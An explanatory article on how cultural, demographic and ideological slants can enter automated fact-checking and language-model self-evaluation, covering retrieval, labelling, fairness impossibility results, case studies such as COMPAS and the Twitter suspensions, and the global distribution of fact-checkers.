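# Cultural, demographic and ideological bias in automated fact-checking and factuality self-evaluation

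## How automated fact-checkers reach a verdict and where a slant can enter

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim is true, usually by finding evidence and comparing the claim with it. The software's verdict is a label such as "true", "false" or "not enough evidence", or some finer grade. Professional fact-checkers can take hours or days to check a single claim (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*), and there are not many of them. Ryan's *2026 census* (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries on June 1, 2026. Social media companies and fact-checking organisations therefore use software for parts of the work, and millions of people ask a chatbot.

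Much of the recent fact-checking software runs on language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Developers also use language models to score the truth of the models' own answers. Both tasks require reference facts, which are the labels, documents or databases that claims are judged against. People choose and produce these reference facts, and some countries, groups and political camps have contributed more than others. This imbalance may produce a slant, meaning a systematic tendency of verdicts, scores or evidence to favour one culture, group or political side.

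"Bias" is a looser word. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, separate statistical bias, such as an unrepresentative sample, from normative bias, which leads to unfair or unequal outcomes. The normative kind comes in several forms:

- Cultural bias favours the knowledge, sources or assumptions of one culture or region. For example, a checker marks a true claim about a South Sudanese peace deal as unproven because nearly all its documents come from American and European newsrooms.
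- Demographic bias runs along lines such as gender, ethnicity, religion or age. For example, a checker labels a health claim false when a woman posts it and true when a man posts the same words.
- Ideological bias favours a political side. For example, a sentence about unemployment gets "half true" under one senator's name and "false" under the name of a senator from the other party.

Cultural, demographic and ideological bias overlap in practice. The dialect of a post, for example, can point to the writer's region, ethnic group and likely vote. Unequal verdicts alone do not prove bias, since one group's claims may be false more often.

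### One claim from South Sudan

On October 16, 2025, a Facebook page in the name of Michael Makuei Lueth, South Sudan's information minister, posted a claim that the country's 2018 peace agreement talks of sharing power but has no provision that allocates positions. A local fact-checking organisation responded the next day in an article that appears in 211 Check's *Misinformation and Disinformation Archives* (2025). South Sudan has few such organisations. Ryan reports that another, The ClarityDesk, started only in June 2025, and counts 61 fact-checking organisations in the United States at the end of that year.

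Human fact-checkers and most automated systems work in roughly the same order. They choose a claim, look for evidence, reach a verdict and explain it.

**Choosing the claim.** 211 Check collects claims from media monitors and from tip lines on WhatsApp, email and phone. Its staff then weigh how fast a claim is spreading, how much harm it could do, how believable and factual it is, and whether public evidence can settle it. Software for this step usually predicts "check-worthiness", commonly defined as whether the general public would want to know the truth. The result depends on who counts as the general public. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, point out that a rumour aimed at one immigrant community fails this test by definition unless it also affects other people. A checker that prioritises what most readers worldwide ask about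 would probably never check the post about the peace agreement.

Guo and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to select claims based only on whether readily available evidence could settle them. This removes the guess about public interest, but the selection is still uneven because evidence is more readily available for some places than for others. Unselected claims get no verdict, so a later test of the verdicts' accuracy will not reveal that they are missing.

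**Searching for evidence.** The writer at 211 Check consulted the agreement itself. Its first chapter sets up a transitional government, and article 1.5 specifies an executive made up of a president, a first vice-president from the main opposition, and four more vice-presidents nominated by named parties and groups. Professional fact-checkers normally work this way. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten of them for *Show Me the Work*, and the interviewees insisted on primary sources such as court documents and official statements. When they had no more documents to check, they contacted officials or academics. Automated systems tend to rely instead on secondary sources such as Wikipedia, news articles and earlier fact-checks, and the standard designs can't contact anyone.

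The search step, called retrieval, is quite mechanical. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) built a typical system as the baseline for *AVeriTeC*, a collection of 4,568 real claims with evidence from the web. The system reduces the claim to its verbs, nouns and adjectives, sends these to Google, and keeps the pages among the first 30 results that predate the claim. It repeats the search with questions that a language model generated about the claim. Then it ranks the sentences on all those pages, first by the words they share with the claim and then with a trained relevance model, and keeps the top three.

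With only three sentences to go on, the verdict on the South Sudanese post depends on whether the search results include the text of the agreement or a decent local report about it. The system's builders choose the search engine, the language of the query, the cut-off and often a list of trusted sites. Neumann and colleagues see a risk in the search engine and the list of trusted sites. A commercial search engine may rank a relevant page low because the site has little traffic, and a crowdsourced credibility list may underrate a reliable outlet that most of the raters have never heard of.

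Some systems let a language model steer the search more directly. In HerO, the system that Bakke and Heggelund examine, a model writes an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim, and the software then looks for real documents that resemble it. What the model learned about South Sudan in training and the wording of the instruction to write the article therefore both affect which documents the software finds.

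**Weighing it and giving a verdict.** The baseline system of Schlichtkrull and colleagues turns each selected sentence into a question and answer, and a trained model marks each pair as supporting the claim, refuting it, or irrelevant. A fixed rule does the rest:

| Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only supporting | Supported |
| Only refuting | Refuted |
| Both | Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking |
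| Neither | Not enough evidence |

Suppose the search finds article 1.5 and also a news report that describes the agreement as a "power-sharing deal". The article refutes the post, but the news report might be taken as support, since the post also says the agreement is about sharing power. The rule would then return "conflicting evidence". The human fact-checker, who had the whole chapter to consult, called the post misleading.

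The same page also claimed that the president has the final say in appointing and dismissing officials, including the first vice-president. 211 Check cites a section that lets the president appoint them in accordance with the agreement, but that leaves the question of dismissal open. Whether the claim is rated half true or lacking enough evidence depends on the available labels, which people also choose. *AVeriTeC* has four labels, the American fact-checker PolitiFact uses six, and one dataset in the survey by Guo and colleagues combines sources that use anywhere from 2 to 27.

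A designer can also choose whether to include source attribution, which tells the system who made a claim. In this case it would have misled the system, because the ministry had declared two weeks earlier that all Facebook accounts in the minister's name were forged.

Guo and colleagues observe that most systems assume a trusted source and in effect define truth as agreement with it, which is why they prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted". A verdict can therefore match its source and still be wrong. If the source has a slant, the verdict will have it too, and an accuracy score computed against that source will not reveal it.

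**Explaining the verdict.** 211 Check publishes its links and method so that readers can repeat the check. Automated explanations began as highlighted words and short summaries, and *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a newer task in which the system generates a full fact-checking article. The known difficulty is faithfulness, because a language model can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the system reached its verdict. Whoever writes the instructions for this step also influences which evidence readers see and the tone in which it is presented. For example, an article could reach the right verdict on the peace agreement but quote only the government's side.

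### Three ways to build a checker

The steps above can run on quite different machinery, and the human choices that matter most differ accordingly.

The oldest kind of automated fact-checker is a classifier trained on claims that people have already labelled. It learns statistical patterns that go with each label. Some early classifiers used no evidence, only the wording of the claim and details such as the speaker. If most posts in a certain style are labelled "false" in the training data, the classifier can count that style against a new post.

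So it matters who made the labels. For *AVeriTeC*, journalists at 50 organisations had picked and judged the claims. Annotators (people who label claims or evidence, in this case through the company Appen) then rewrote each claim to make sense on its own, and others used the web to answer questions about it and gave a provisional verdict. Another annotator, who had not seen the journalists' article, gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if they differed again, Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes claims on which careful people disagree, and those may well be the ones where culture or politics matters most. All the fact-checking articles were in English, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that the labels are subject to the biases of the journalists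 and annotators.

A language model answering from memory doesn't need a set of labelled claims. It is given a claim and some instructions, and its verdict depends on what it learned in training, so it matters which sites and languages the training text included and how much of each. That text may have included the 2018 agreement, a few foreign news summaries of it, or nothing about it, and a reader can't tell which from the verdict alone. The instructions come from the operator, the company or person who sets the model up. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions that define the task and list the allowed labels, including "Not Enough Information". Leaving out that option forces the model to guess when it doesn't know. An operator who adds "rely on official sources" favours the government in any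 dispute with its critics, perhaps without noticing.

A language model can be given evidence along with the claim, either from open web search or from a fixed collection of documents. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares results on the same claims for systems with no evidence, systems that searched the web, and systems that used a store of roughly 1,000 web articles per claim. A collection counts as curated evidence when people have chosen its documents in advance for quality. DeVerna and colleagues built one from 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the model the three, six or nine summaries closest to each claim. Every summary included PolitiFact's own verdict, so the task was closer to looking up an answer than working one out. This is sensible for a claim that PolitiFact has already checked, but it would help very little with the post about South Sudan.

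A model given documents still draws on what it learned in training. The documents can conflict with that knowledge, and Bakke and Heggelund cite research in which models could not consistently tell which was correct.

### When a model judges its own answers

Self-evaluation is a model's own estimate of whether its answer is correct. In the simplest form, the model states its confidence along with its answer, for example that it is 80% sure. Developers can also estimate confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses such signals to check claims. Stated confidence is useful only to the extent that it matches how often the answers are right, a property called calibration.

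A model can also score its own draft. It splits a long answer into separate statements, judges each one from memory or against documents, and corrects or drops the doubtful ones. Finally, developers can use truthfulness scores in training. They score a model's answers with a second model, called a reward model, and adjust the first model until its answers score well.

A weakness of self-evaluation is that the answer and the judgement often come from the same training text. If a model has learned a wrong account of the peace agreement from a hundred news pages, it will probably repeat the error with high confidence, and asking it five more times will produce five more votes for the error. Where there is little training text, the model can get a local fact right but report low confidence, and a cautious operator's settings then suppress the answer. With a reward model, the people who chose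 its labels and reference facts have decided what counts as truthful, and their choices become part of the trained model, where users can't look them up.

### What different studies can answer

Researchers usually examine this process at one point, and what they can learn depends on which point they pick.

- Inspections of reference facts and source ratings ask whose knowledge the documents, databases and credibility lists contain, and whose is missing.
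- Studies of annotators ask whether people from different groups label the same claim differently.
- Training experiments ask whether a change in the training data changes the verdicts.
- Experiments with minimal pairs, two test items that are the same except for one feature, ask whether the wording, the speaker or the evidence alone can move a verdict.
- Comparisons with professional fact-checkers ask how often a system agrees with them, and whether that varies by region, language or party.
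- Tests of self-evaluation ask whether factuality scores (the share of statements in a text that the reference facts support) and stated confidence are equally dependable across topics and groups.
- Studies of chatbots in public use ask what people actually receive when they check a claim, and what it does to their beliefs.
- Trials of remedies ask whether a given change reduces a slant, and at what cost in accuracy.

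## When an unequal result counts as bias

A checker that flags one group's claims as false 50% more often than another's may be biased, but a checker that makes mistakes at the same rate for both groups can produce the same gap. To find out which has happened, a researcher needs to calculate the error rate for each group using reference labels that are themselves unbiased, and getting those labels is harder than doing the calculation.

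### Equal errors, unequal flags

Two hypothetical groups, A and B, make 1,000 claims each. In group A 400 of the claims are false, and in group B 200 are, so the base rates of false claims are 40% and 20%. A checker catches 80% of the false claims in each group, which gives it a miss rate of 20% for both. It also wrongly labels 10% of the true claims in each group as false, which gives it a false alarm rate of 10% for both.

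| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 400 | 200 |
| True claims | 600 | 800 |
| False claims flagged (80%) | 320 | 160 |
| True claims flagged (10%) | 60 | 80 |
| All flags | 380 | 240 |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 67% |

Group A gets 58% more flags only because it makes more false claims. Group B is also at a disadvantage, since a third of its flags are wrong, compared with about a sixth of group A's. This is because group B makes more true claims that can be flagged by mistake and fewer false ones to catch. A reader who trusts every flag equally will be misled about group B more often.

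The developer could equalise the flags by lowering group A's to 240 or raising group B's to 380, but either change would make the checker less accurate. To give group A 240 flags with the same number of false alarms, the checker would have to catch only 180 of the group's 400 false claims, which raises the miss rate from 20% to 55%. To give group B 380 flags, it would have to flag at least 180 true claims, even if it caught all 200 false ones.

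Suppose the checker flags a share c of false claims and a share f of true ones in both groups. Group A then gets 400c + 600f flags and group B gets 200c + 800f. These totals are equal only when c equals f, which means the checker flags true and false claims at the same rate. So if a checker flags false claims at a higher rate than true ones, the two groups can get equal numbers of flags only if their error rates differ.

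A developer might instead want a flag to be equally reliable in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation for this case:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × c

Here p is the base rate, r is the share of flags that are right, and c is the share of false claims caught. If r and c are the same in both groups and p differs, the false alarm rates must differ. For 84% of group B's flags to be right while the checker still catches 80% of the group's false claims, group B's false alarm rate must drop to 3.75%, or 30 true claims out of 800. A truthful speaker in group A would then be more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

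Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a commercial score of how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica had called it biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend got a high-risk score about twice as often as white defendants who did not. The company replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were roughly correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A shorter version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016), gives false alarm rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and miss rates of 28% and 48%. Together, these rates imply that high-risk scores were right about 62% of the time for Black defendants and 59% of the time for white defendants.

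Many checkers give a probability and leave the cut-off to the operator, but the conflict remains. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set three conditions for such scores. For fact-checking, the first is that scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the claims rated 70% likely to be false are false. The second is that false claims should get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that true claims should too. They proved that no method can meet all three unless both groups have the same share of false claims or the predictions are perfect.

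The invented groups show why. Call the average score of false claims y and the average score of true claims x. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of false claims in each group:

- Group A: 400y + 600x = 400, so x = 2/3 × (1 − y)
- Group B: 200y + 800x = 200, so x = 1/4 × (1 − y)

Both can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, meaning every false claim scores 100% and every true one scores zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: scores can be nearly fair only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. Their result applies to human judges as much as to software.

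Almost any checker will look biased on some measure, so the measure should fit the harm in question. Neumann and colleagues distinguish the people who make claims from those the claims describe and those who read them. For someone who posts a true claim, the false alarm rate matters most. If a platform gives every flagged post the same penalty, the average penalty for truthful speakers differs between groups by that penalty times the difference in false alarm rates. A reader deciding whether to believe a flag needs to know what share of flags are correct. A community targeted by false rumours is harmed when the checker misses them, so miss rates should be compared by whom the claims are about, regardless of who posted them.

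### When the labels are slanted

The analysis so far assumes that somebody knows which claims are false. Suppose the people who write the reference labels distrust group A and mark 100 of its 600 true claims as false. A checker that copies their labels exactly will score 100% against those labels in both groups, but it will wrongly flag one in six of group A's true claims and none of group B's.

A checker that gets every claim right will look worse when measured against the slanted labels. It will score only 90% accuracy for group A and miss 20% of that group's claims labeled false, so a researcher might conclude that it is too lenient on group A. The slanted labels also raise group A's apparent rate of false claims from 40% to 50%, which makes the extra flags seem justified.

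None of the fairness measures can detect this, because they all assume the labels are correct. COMPAS has a similar problem. "Reoffended" in such data means the police arrested someone again, which depends partly on where the police look.

Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) argue in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* that if researchers decide for themselves what counts as misinformation, a finding that some trait predicts belief in misinformation might only mean that it predicts belief in things the researchers dislike. They add that relying on fact-checkers doesn't remove the problem, since fact-checkers who agree may share a bias. One response is to take the labels from people on both sides of the dispute.

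### Suspensions on Twitter after the 2020 election

American conservatives have long complained that social media companies punish them more than liberals. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four co-authors published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

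The researchers then asked whether the two groups had behaved differently before the election. They took the 20 highest-volume news sites in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news) and had eight professional fact-checkers rate how trustworthy each site was. Because critics could dismiss those ratings as liberal opinion, they also collected ratings from laypeople, a politically balanced sample of 970 Republicans and Democrats according to *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. By the laypeople's ratings, the median user in the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median user in the Biden group. The Trump group still shared far more of them when the researchers counted only the Republicans' ratings.

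The base rates differed between the two sides, so even a politically neutral policy against misinformation would have suspended more Trump supporters. The unequal suspensions alone are therefore evidence of neither bias nor neutrality, and the researchers accept that their analysis does not rule out bias at Twitter. Ruling it out would require each side's error rates, meaning how many users Twitter suspended without good reason and how many it should have suspended but didn't. But nobody outside the company knew why it had suspended each account.

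The Republican-only ratings address the worry about who writes the labels well. They also don't seem to reflect a general dislike of conservative media, because the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* were among the sites rated relatively high, while the lowest ratings went to obscure sites such as Before It's News. But the raters judged sites, and sharing a link to an untrustworthy site doesn't necessarily mean sharing a false claim. Nine months before the study came out, Uscinski and colleagues had recommended that researchers describe such material as coming from outlets that raters disfavour and leave open whether it is false.

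The size of the gap can also depend on the period studied. Reason points out that Trump's supporters were bound to share more claims about a stolen election in 2020, and suggests that Democrats probably shared more dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat after 2016. Mosleh and co-authors found a similar pattern in seven other datasets covering 2016 to 2023 and people from 16 countries, so one election can't be the whole explanation. They warn, however, that politically active users are not typical of voters. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) also reports a party gap in X's Community Notes, where users write and rate the corrections.

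### Whether political claims have a neutral verdict

Balanced raters are not much help if a claim has no definite answer. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argue that this is true of many of the claims fact-checkers rate. They say fact-checkers assume that political facts are unambiguous, and so treat politicians who disagree with them as liars. They object that fact-checkers choose claims unsystematically, which can give a false picture of who is honest, and give a single rating to statements that contain several claims. They also criticize fact-checkers for rating predictions, which nobody can verify yet, and statements about causes, which experts may dispute for decades.

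Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the two critics had taken some of their examples from outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently, and that they had not measured how common the faults were. Amazeen also presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that shared political bias would explain this agreement just as well as shared access to the truth.

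Uscinski is right about the logic, since the slanted labellers in the invented example could agree perfectly with one another. But agreement does rule out verdicts depending mostly on who writes them. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) compared Snopes and PolitiFact and, after some adjustments, found only one conflicting verdict among 749 matching claims. However, both organisations had chosen to check these claims, which may be clearer than the rest. *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (Nieminen and Sankari, 2021) cites earlier research that found good agreement on obvious truths and falsehoods but less on ambiguous statements.

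Nieminen and Sankari also supply the measurement that Amazeen found missing. In a random sample of 858 PolitiFact checks, they found that 33% gave one rating to a statement containing several claims. They also found that 11% of the checks rated a claim that could not be checked, mostly because it was vague or about the future.

Both faults can occur together, as with President Trump's remark "I've stopped six wars", which PolitiFact rated "mostly false". AEI, a right-leaning American think tank, objects that the rating is only an opinion about the evidence, because nobody can know what would have happened without Trump. The objection has force against a verdict on whether Trump stopped the wars, but it is too sweeping, because whether there were six wars and whether the fighting stopped are matters of record. A checker that split the remark could give verdicts on those two points and mark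 the causal claim as disputed, but software trained on PolitiFact's labels learns to produce a single grade.

The best evidence on how fact-checkers choose which politicians to check goes against the charge of partisanship. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of the US Congress from 2018 to 2021, including members it never checked. After they accounted for prominence, online behaviour and other factors, being a Republican made a difference of 0.03 checks a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Congressional leaders received about two more checks a year than other members.

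The selection is uneven in other ways. A fifth of the members received 90% of the checks, and members from Arkansas, Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming received none. Greene and colleagues warn that a tool built on these data may do badly on the kinds of claims that less prominent politicians make. They did not test whether PolitiFact rates the two parties' statements by the same standard.

Graves (2017), in *Anatomy of a Fact Check*, defends fact-checking on other grounds. Graves watched fact-checkers at work and describes a practical method that can produce sound judgements even on politically charged claims. Because fact-checkers publish their steps, readers can find the step they disagree with. Software would struggle to give readers the same ability if its explanations didn't reflect how it reached its verdicts.

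### Whether a checker should know who is speaking

Hiding the speaker's name seems like a simple safeguard. Whether a sentence is true usually doesn't depend on who says it, and Neumann and colleagues consider it a matter of justice that platforms treat speakers equally, whatever their group.

Different base rates can also lead a checker to judge the same claim differently depending on who makes it. Suppose a checker finds evidence that is twice as likely to turn up for a false claim as for a true one. If 40% of claims from group A are false and 20% from group B are, a checker using the speaker's group should put the chance that the claim is false at 57% for a speaker from group A and 33% for one from group B. If it flags anything above 50%, it will flag only the speaker from group A. Using the group in this way can raise average accuracy, but it makes true claims from group A more likely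 to be flagged because other members of the group make false ones.

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that blindness to the speaker's identity is nevertheless the wrong general rule. It suits claims that a checker can verify directly, such as a proof or a calculation. But much of what people tell an AI system is testimony, which it cannot verify, so the speaker's identity is part of the evidence. A politician who criticises their own party harms their own interests, which can be a reason to believe the criticism.

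Loi's concern is that current models use sources without any stated rule. In an exploratory audit, one model gave an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public debt a lower score under the name of a Social Democratic leader, because the position did not fit the party. In another conversation it gave an argument for reforming the limit a higher score under the name of a fiscal conservative, for whom that position was just as unexpected. (Loi's later preregistered experiment also found that the effect of a source depends on the content of the argument.)

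Loi proposes open rules that apply in the same way to every political side. A model should assess separately how good the argument is, how credible the source is on the subject, and whether the source really said it. It should give extra credit for a statement against the speaker's interest only if the attribution is genuine and the speaker really stands to lose by making it. Predictions of what a source will say must be based on documented commitments and track records, never on stereotypes about a group. This last rule would exclude the calculation with groups A and B.

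For many claims, the two approaches give the same answer. If official statistics settle a claim about unemployment, the senator's name should make no difference under either approach. The approaches give different answers for a claim like this invented one: "The plant put 40 tonnes of solvent into the river last year, twice the legal limit." In this example, the legal limit is 20 tonnes and there are no public measurements of the discharge.

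A blind checker can confirm the limit and the multiplication, but it has to answer "not enough evidence" whoever made the claim. A checker following Loi's rules handles the limit and the multiplication the same way, but it also takes into account who reported the 40 tonnes. If the plant's owner did, the admission is some evidence that the claim is true, because the owner risks fines and lawsuits by making it. If a group campaigning to close the plant did, its name adds little, though any measurements it published would count. By the same rule, if the claim were "The plant put no solvent into the river last year," the owner's word would add little and the campaigners' word would add a good deal.

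Here Loi's rules seem better, because the blind checker ignores an admission that any competent journalist would use. But they can also introduce new errors. The statement might be forged, like the posts under the South Sudanese minister's name, or the owner might admit to 40 tonnes to hide a true figure of 90.

Such a checker is also hard to audit. Loi accepts that some sources risk more than others by contradicting their own side, and would let the model judge that risk in context, so two systems that follow the same rules may reach different verdicts. A tester can swap the names and measure the gap in scores, but under these rules a gap is not automatically a fault. The tester also has to judge whether the model's stated reasons justify the gap, and Loi concedes that those reasons may not reflect how the model arrived at its score.

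## What inspection of reference facts and source ratings shows

Researchers can look for a slant in reference material without running an automated fact-checker. They examine where human fact-checkers work and which claims they pick, whom an encyclopedia covers, and how raters score news outlets.

### Where fact-checkers work

A checker that looks up earlier fact-checks can find only what somebody has already written. Neumann and colleagues gave this count in 2022:

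| Continent | Fact-checking organisations | People (billions) | Organisations per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 81 | 0.60 | 136 |
| Europe | 99 | 0.75 | 133 |
| Australia | 5 | 0.04 | 119 |
| South America | 39 | 0.43 | 90 |
| Africa | 34 | 1.37 | 25 |
| Asia | 87 | 4.68 | 19 |

The figure for Africa is out of date. In *2025 census*, Ryan (2025) counted 66 or 67 projects there between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, when Europe had 139 and South America 38 or 39. With the same population figures, Europe had about 185 projects per billion people and Africa 48, so Europe's lead has shrunk from more than fivefold to just under fourfold. Some of the change may come from better counting, because Ryan's team adds older projects to its totals when it discovers them. Ryan reported a year later that every continent except Australia lost a handful of projects in 2025, so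 the proportions have probably not changed much since.

Differences between countries can be even larger. India has about two dozen projects for more than 1.4 billion people, while the United States has 61 for roughly 340 million.

Funding also affects what gets checked. Early in 2025, nearly 160 fact-checking projects, about a third of the world's total, took part in a programme in which Meta pays fact-checkers to rate posts on Facebook and Instagram. Participants that belong to the International Fact-Checking Network, an association with a shared code of standards, got on average about 45% of their 2024 revenue from Meta. The programme does not pay them to check rumours that spread by radio. Meta has since ended the programme in the United States. The International Fact-Checking Network (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries, and Ryan reports that three quarters of them called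 themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis.

Neumann and colleagues argue that when a Western organisation checks a claim from elsewhere, it applies a Western perspective and may lack context. Their example is *The New York Times*, which reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and later acknowledged failings in its treatment of sources. This shows that a respected source can be badly wrong about another country, but the example comes from ordinary reporting rather than fact-checking, and nobody has used it to estimate how often fact-checkers make such mistakes.

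### Which claims they choose, and whether they agree

Snopes, an American fact-checking site, writes about whatever most of its readers are asking about. PolitiFact considers whether a statement is verifiable, significant, possibly misleading and likely to spread, and whether an ordinary person would wonder if it is true. Criteria this broad leave fact-checkers a lot of discretion. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) describes a dataset of 880 sentences from American political debates in 2016 that some fact-checkers had picked out. All nine sources agreed on only one sentence, seven agreed on 12, and four agreed on 97.

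The overlap is just as small in most archives. *Lost in translation* (2023) searched a worldwide collection and found that 11.7% of fact-checks examined a claim that somebody had already checked. That figure ranges from 7% to 32%, depending on how similar two claims must be to count as the same. *FACTors* (2025) summarises a comparison of 1,503 checks by PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*, of which only 77 overlapped. Overlap was much higher for one closely watched speaker. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) found that the *Post* had also checked 77% of the statements by President Trump that PolitiFact checked, probably because the *Post* was trying to log every false or misleading thing he said.

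One organisation's archive is therefore a sample that its editors chose, and another's would contain mostly different claims. Politics may influence the choice. Louis-Sidois's *Both Judge and Party?* examined the six main general-interest fact-checkers in France, all of which belong to media outlets and promise to be non-partisan. They were less likely to check people and groups on their own outlet's side of politics. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) compared three fact-checkers from the United States and three from India. They covered nearly the same politicians, but about half their articles had little overlap in topic with anything the others published within 15 days. All three American fact-checkers portrayed Trump very negatively. Check Your Fact, which belonged to the conservative Daily Caller, was exactly as negative as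 PolitiFact, so a left-wing slant can't easily explain the negative coverage.

*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) reports that false statements in American fact-checkers' archives were more likely than true ones to mention Democrats, while mentions of Republicans did not differ significantly between the two. Many of these false statements may be attacks on the Democrats they mention, but a classifier trained on such an archive could still learn to treat a Democrat's name as a sign that a claim is false.

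When two organisations do check the same claim, their rate of agreement depends on what counts as a disagreement. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* found only one conflict among 749 matching claims from Snopes and PolitiFact, after the researchers had examined the differing ratings by hand and set aside minor differences. In Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement*, 228 of the 749 pairs (30%) have conflicting ratings at the start. The one remaining conflict arose because PolitiFact took "anyone" to mean "any American" and rated the claim mostly false, according to *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023).

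Minor differences may not matter to a reader, but a developer who merges the two archives without the sorting will get inconsistent labels for nearly a third of the shared claims. The stricter comparison of PolitiFact and the *Post* found the same verdict on 49 of the 77 shared claims, or 64%. The 749 matches are only 6.4% of the claims Lee and colleagues compared, and nobody knows whether the two organisations would agree on the rest.

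### Guessing a fact-checker's motives from its record

Fact-checkers choose which claims to check, so critics often take the resulting counts as proof of bias. In *Why Us and not Them?*, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025) built a mathematical model to find which motives could produce such counts. They started with PolitiFact's articles from January 2009 to January 2013, which covered about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats. PolitiFact rated 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones "half true" or worse. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois count all of these as false.

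In the model, a Democrat and a Republican compete over an issue on which at least one of them has a true fact. A politician who has none can either admit it and lose the election or invent one. If both politicians report a fact, the fact-checker picks one of the two facts and reveals whether it is true. A politician caught inventing a fact loses the election and suffers shame.

Suppose the fact-checker only wants to catch as many false claims as possible, whichever side makes them. If Republicans made more of them, the fact-checker would check only Republicans. Republicans would then stop making false claims, and the fact-checker would catch more by checking Democrats instead. The situation is stable only when both sides' claims are equally likely to be false. An impartial fact-checker should therefore find the same share of false claims on each side, but PolitiFact did not.

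Two kinds of biased fact-checker can produce PolitiFact's pattern. One strongly prefers Democrats, and likes to catch Republicans making false claims and to confirm that Democrats are right. The other weakly prefers Republicans, and likes to catch anyone making false claims, especially Democrats.

An invented example that satisfies the model's equations shows how close the two can be. Out of 100 issues, only the Democrat has a true fact on 60, only the Republican on 20, and both on 20. The shame of getting caught matters a tenth as much as winning the election.

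| | Weak preference for Republicans | Strong preference for Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for catching a false Republican claim | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for catching a false Democratic claim | 2 | 0 |
| Reward for confirming a true Democratic claim | 0 | 2/3 |
| Share of checks that go to Republicans | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Republican claims that are false | 50% | 50% |
| Democratic claims that are false | 25% | 25% |

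In both columns, the Democrat always invents a fact when she has none, and the Republican does so two thirds of the time. As a result, both politicians report a fact on 80 of the 100 issues. The Republican's fact is false on 40 of those issues, and the Democrat's is false on 20.

Checking the Republican has a 50% chance of earning the fact-checker 1, or 0.5 on average. Checking the Democrat earns 2 a quarter of the time if the fact-checker weakly prefers Republicans, and 2/3 three quarters of the time if it strongly prefers Democrats. Both also average 0.5, so the fact-checker has no reason to change its habits in either case. The published record is also identical, so the counts alone cannot show which side the fact-checker prefers.

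Andreottola and Louis-Sidois offer an innocent explanation for PolitiFact's weak but surprising preference for Republicans. Readers of fact-checks seem to be mostly left-leaning and probably hear more false claims from Democrats, so a fact-checker that wants to correct what its readers hear would prioritize those claims.

The model supports the argument that PolitiFact is partial much less strongly than the argument that motives can't be inferred from counts. The first argument assumes that politicians invent less when they expect more checks, and that fact-checkers choose their targets to catch lies. If politicians mostly ignore fact-checkers, an impartial fact-checker will find more false statements on whichever side makes more of them. As for how targets are chosen, Greene and colleagues found that members of Congress were checked in later years mainly because of their fame.

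### Encyclopedias and databases

Automated checkers also rely heavily on Wikipedia and on Wikidata, a database of short factual statements that links articles on the same subject across languages. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) connects 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to supporting passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia, as of November 1, 2025. In this collection, 77% of the people are male and 22% are female. Europe and North America, where about 17% of the world's people live, account for 52% of the subjects with map coordinates. Another 17% of these subjects are in East Asia and 8% are in South Asia.

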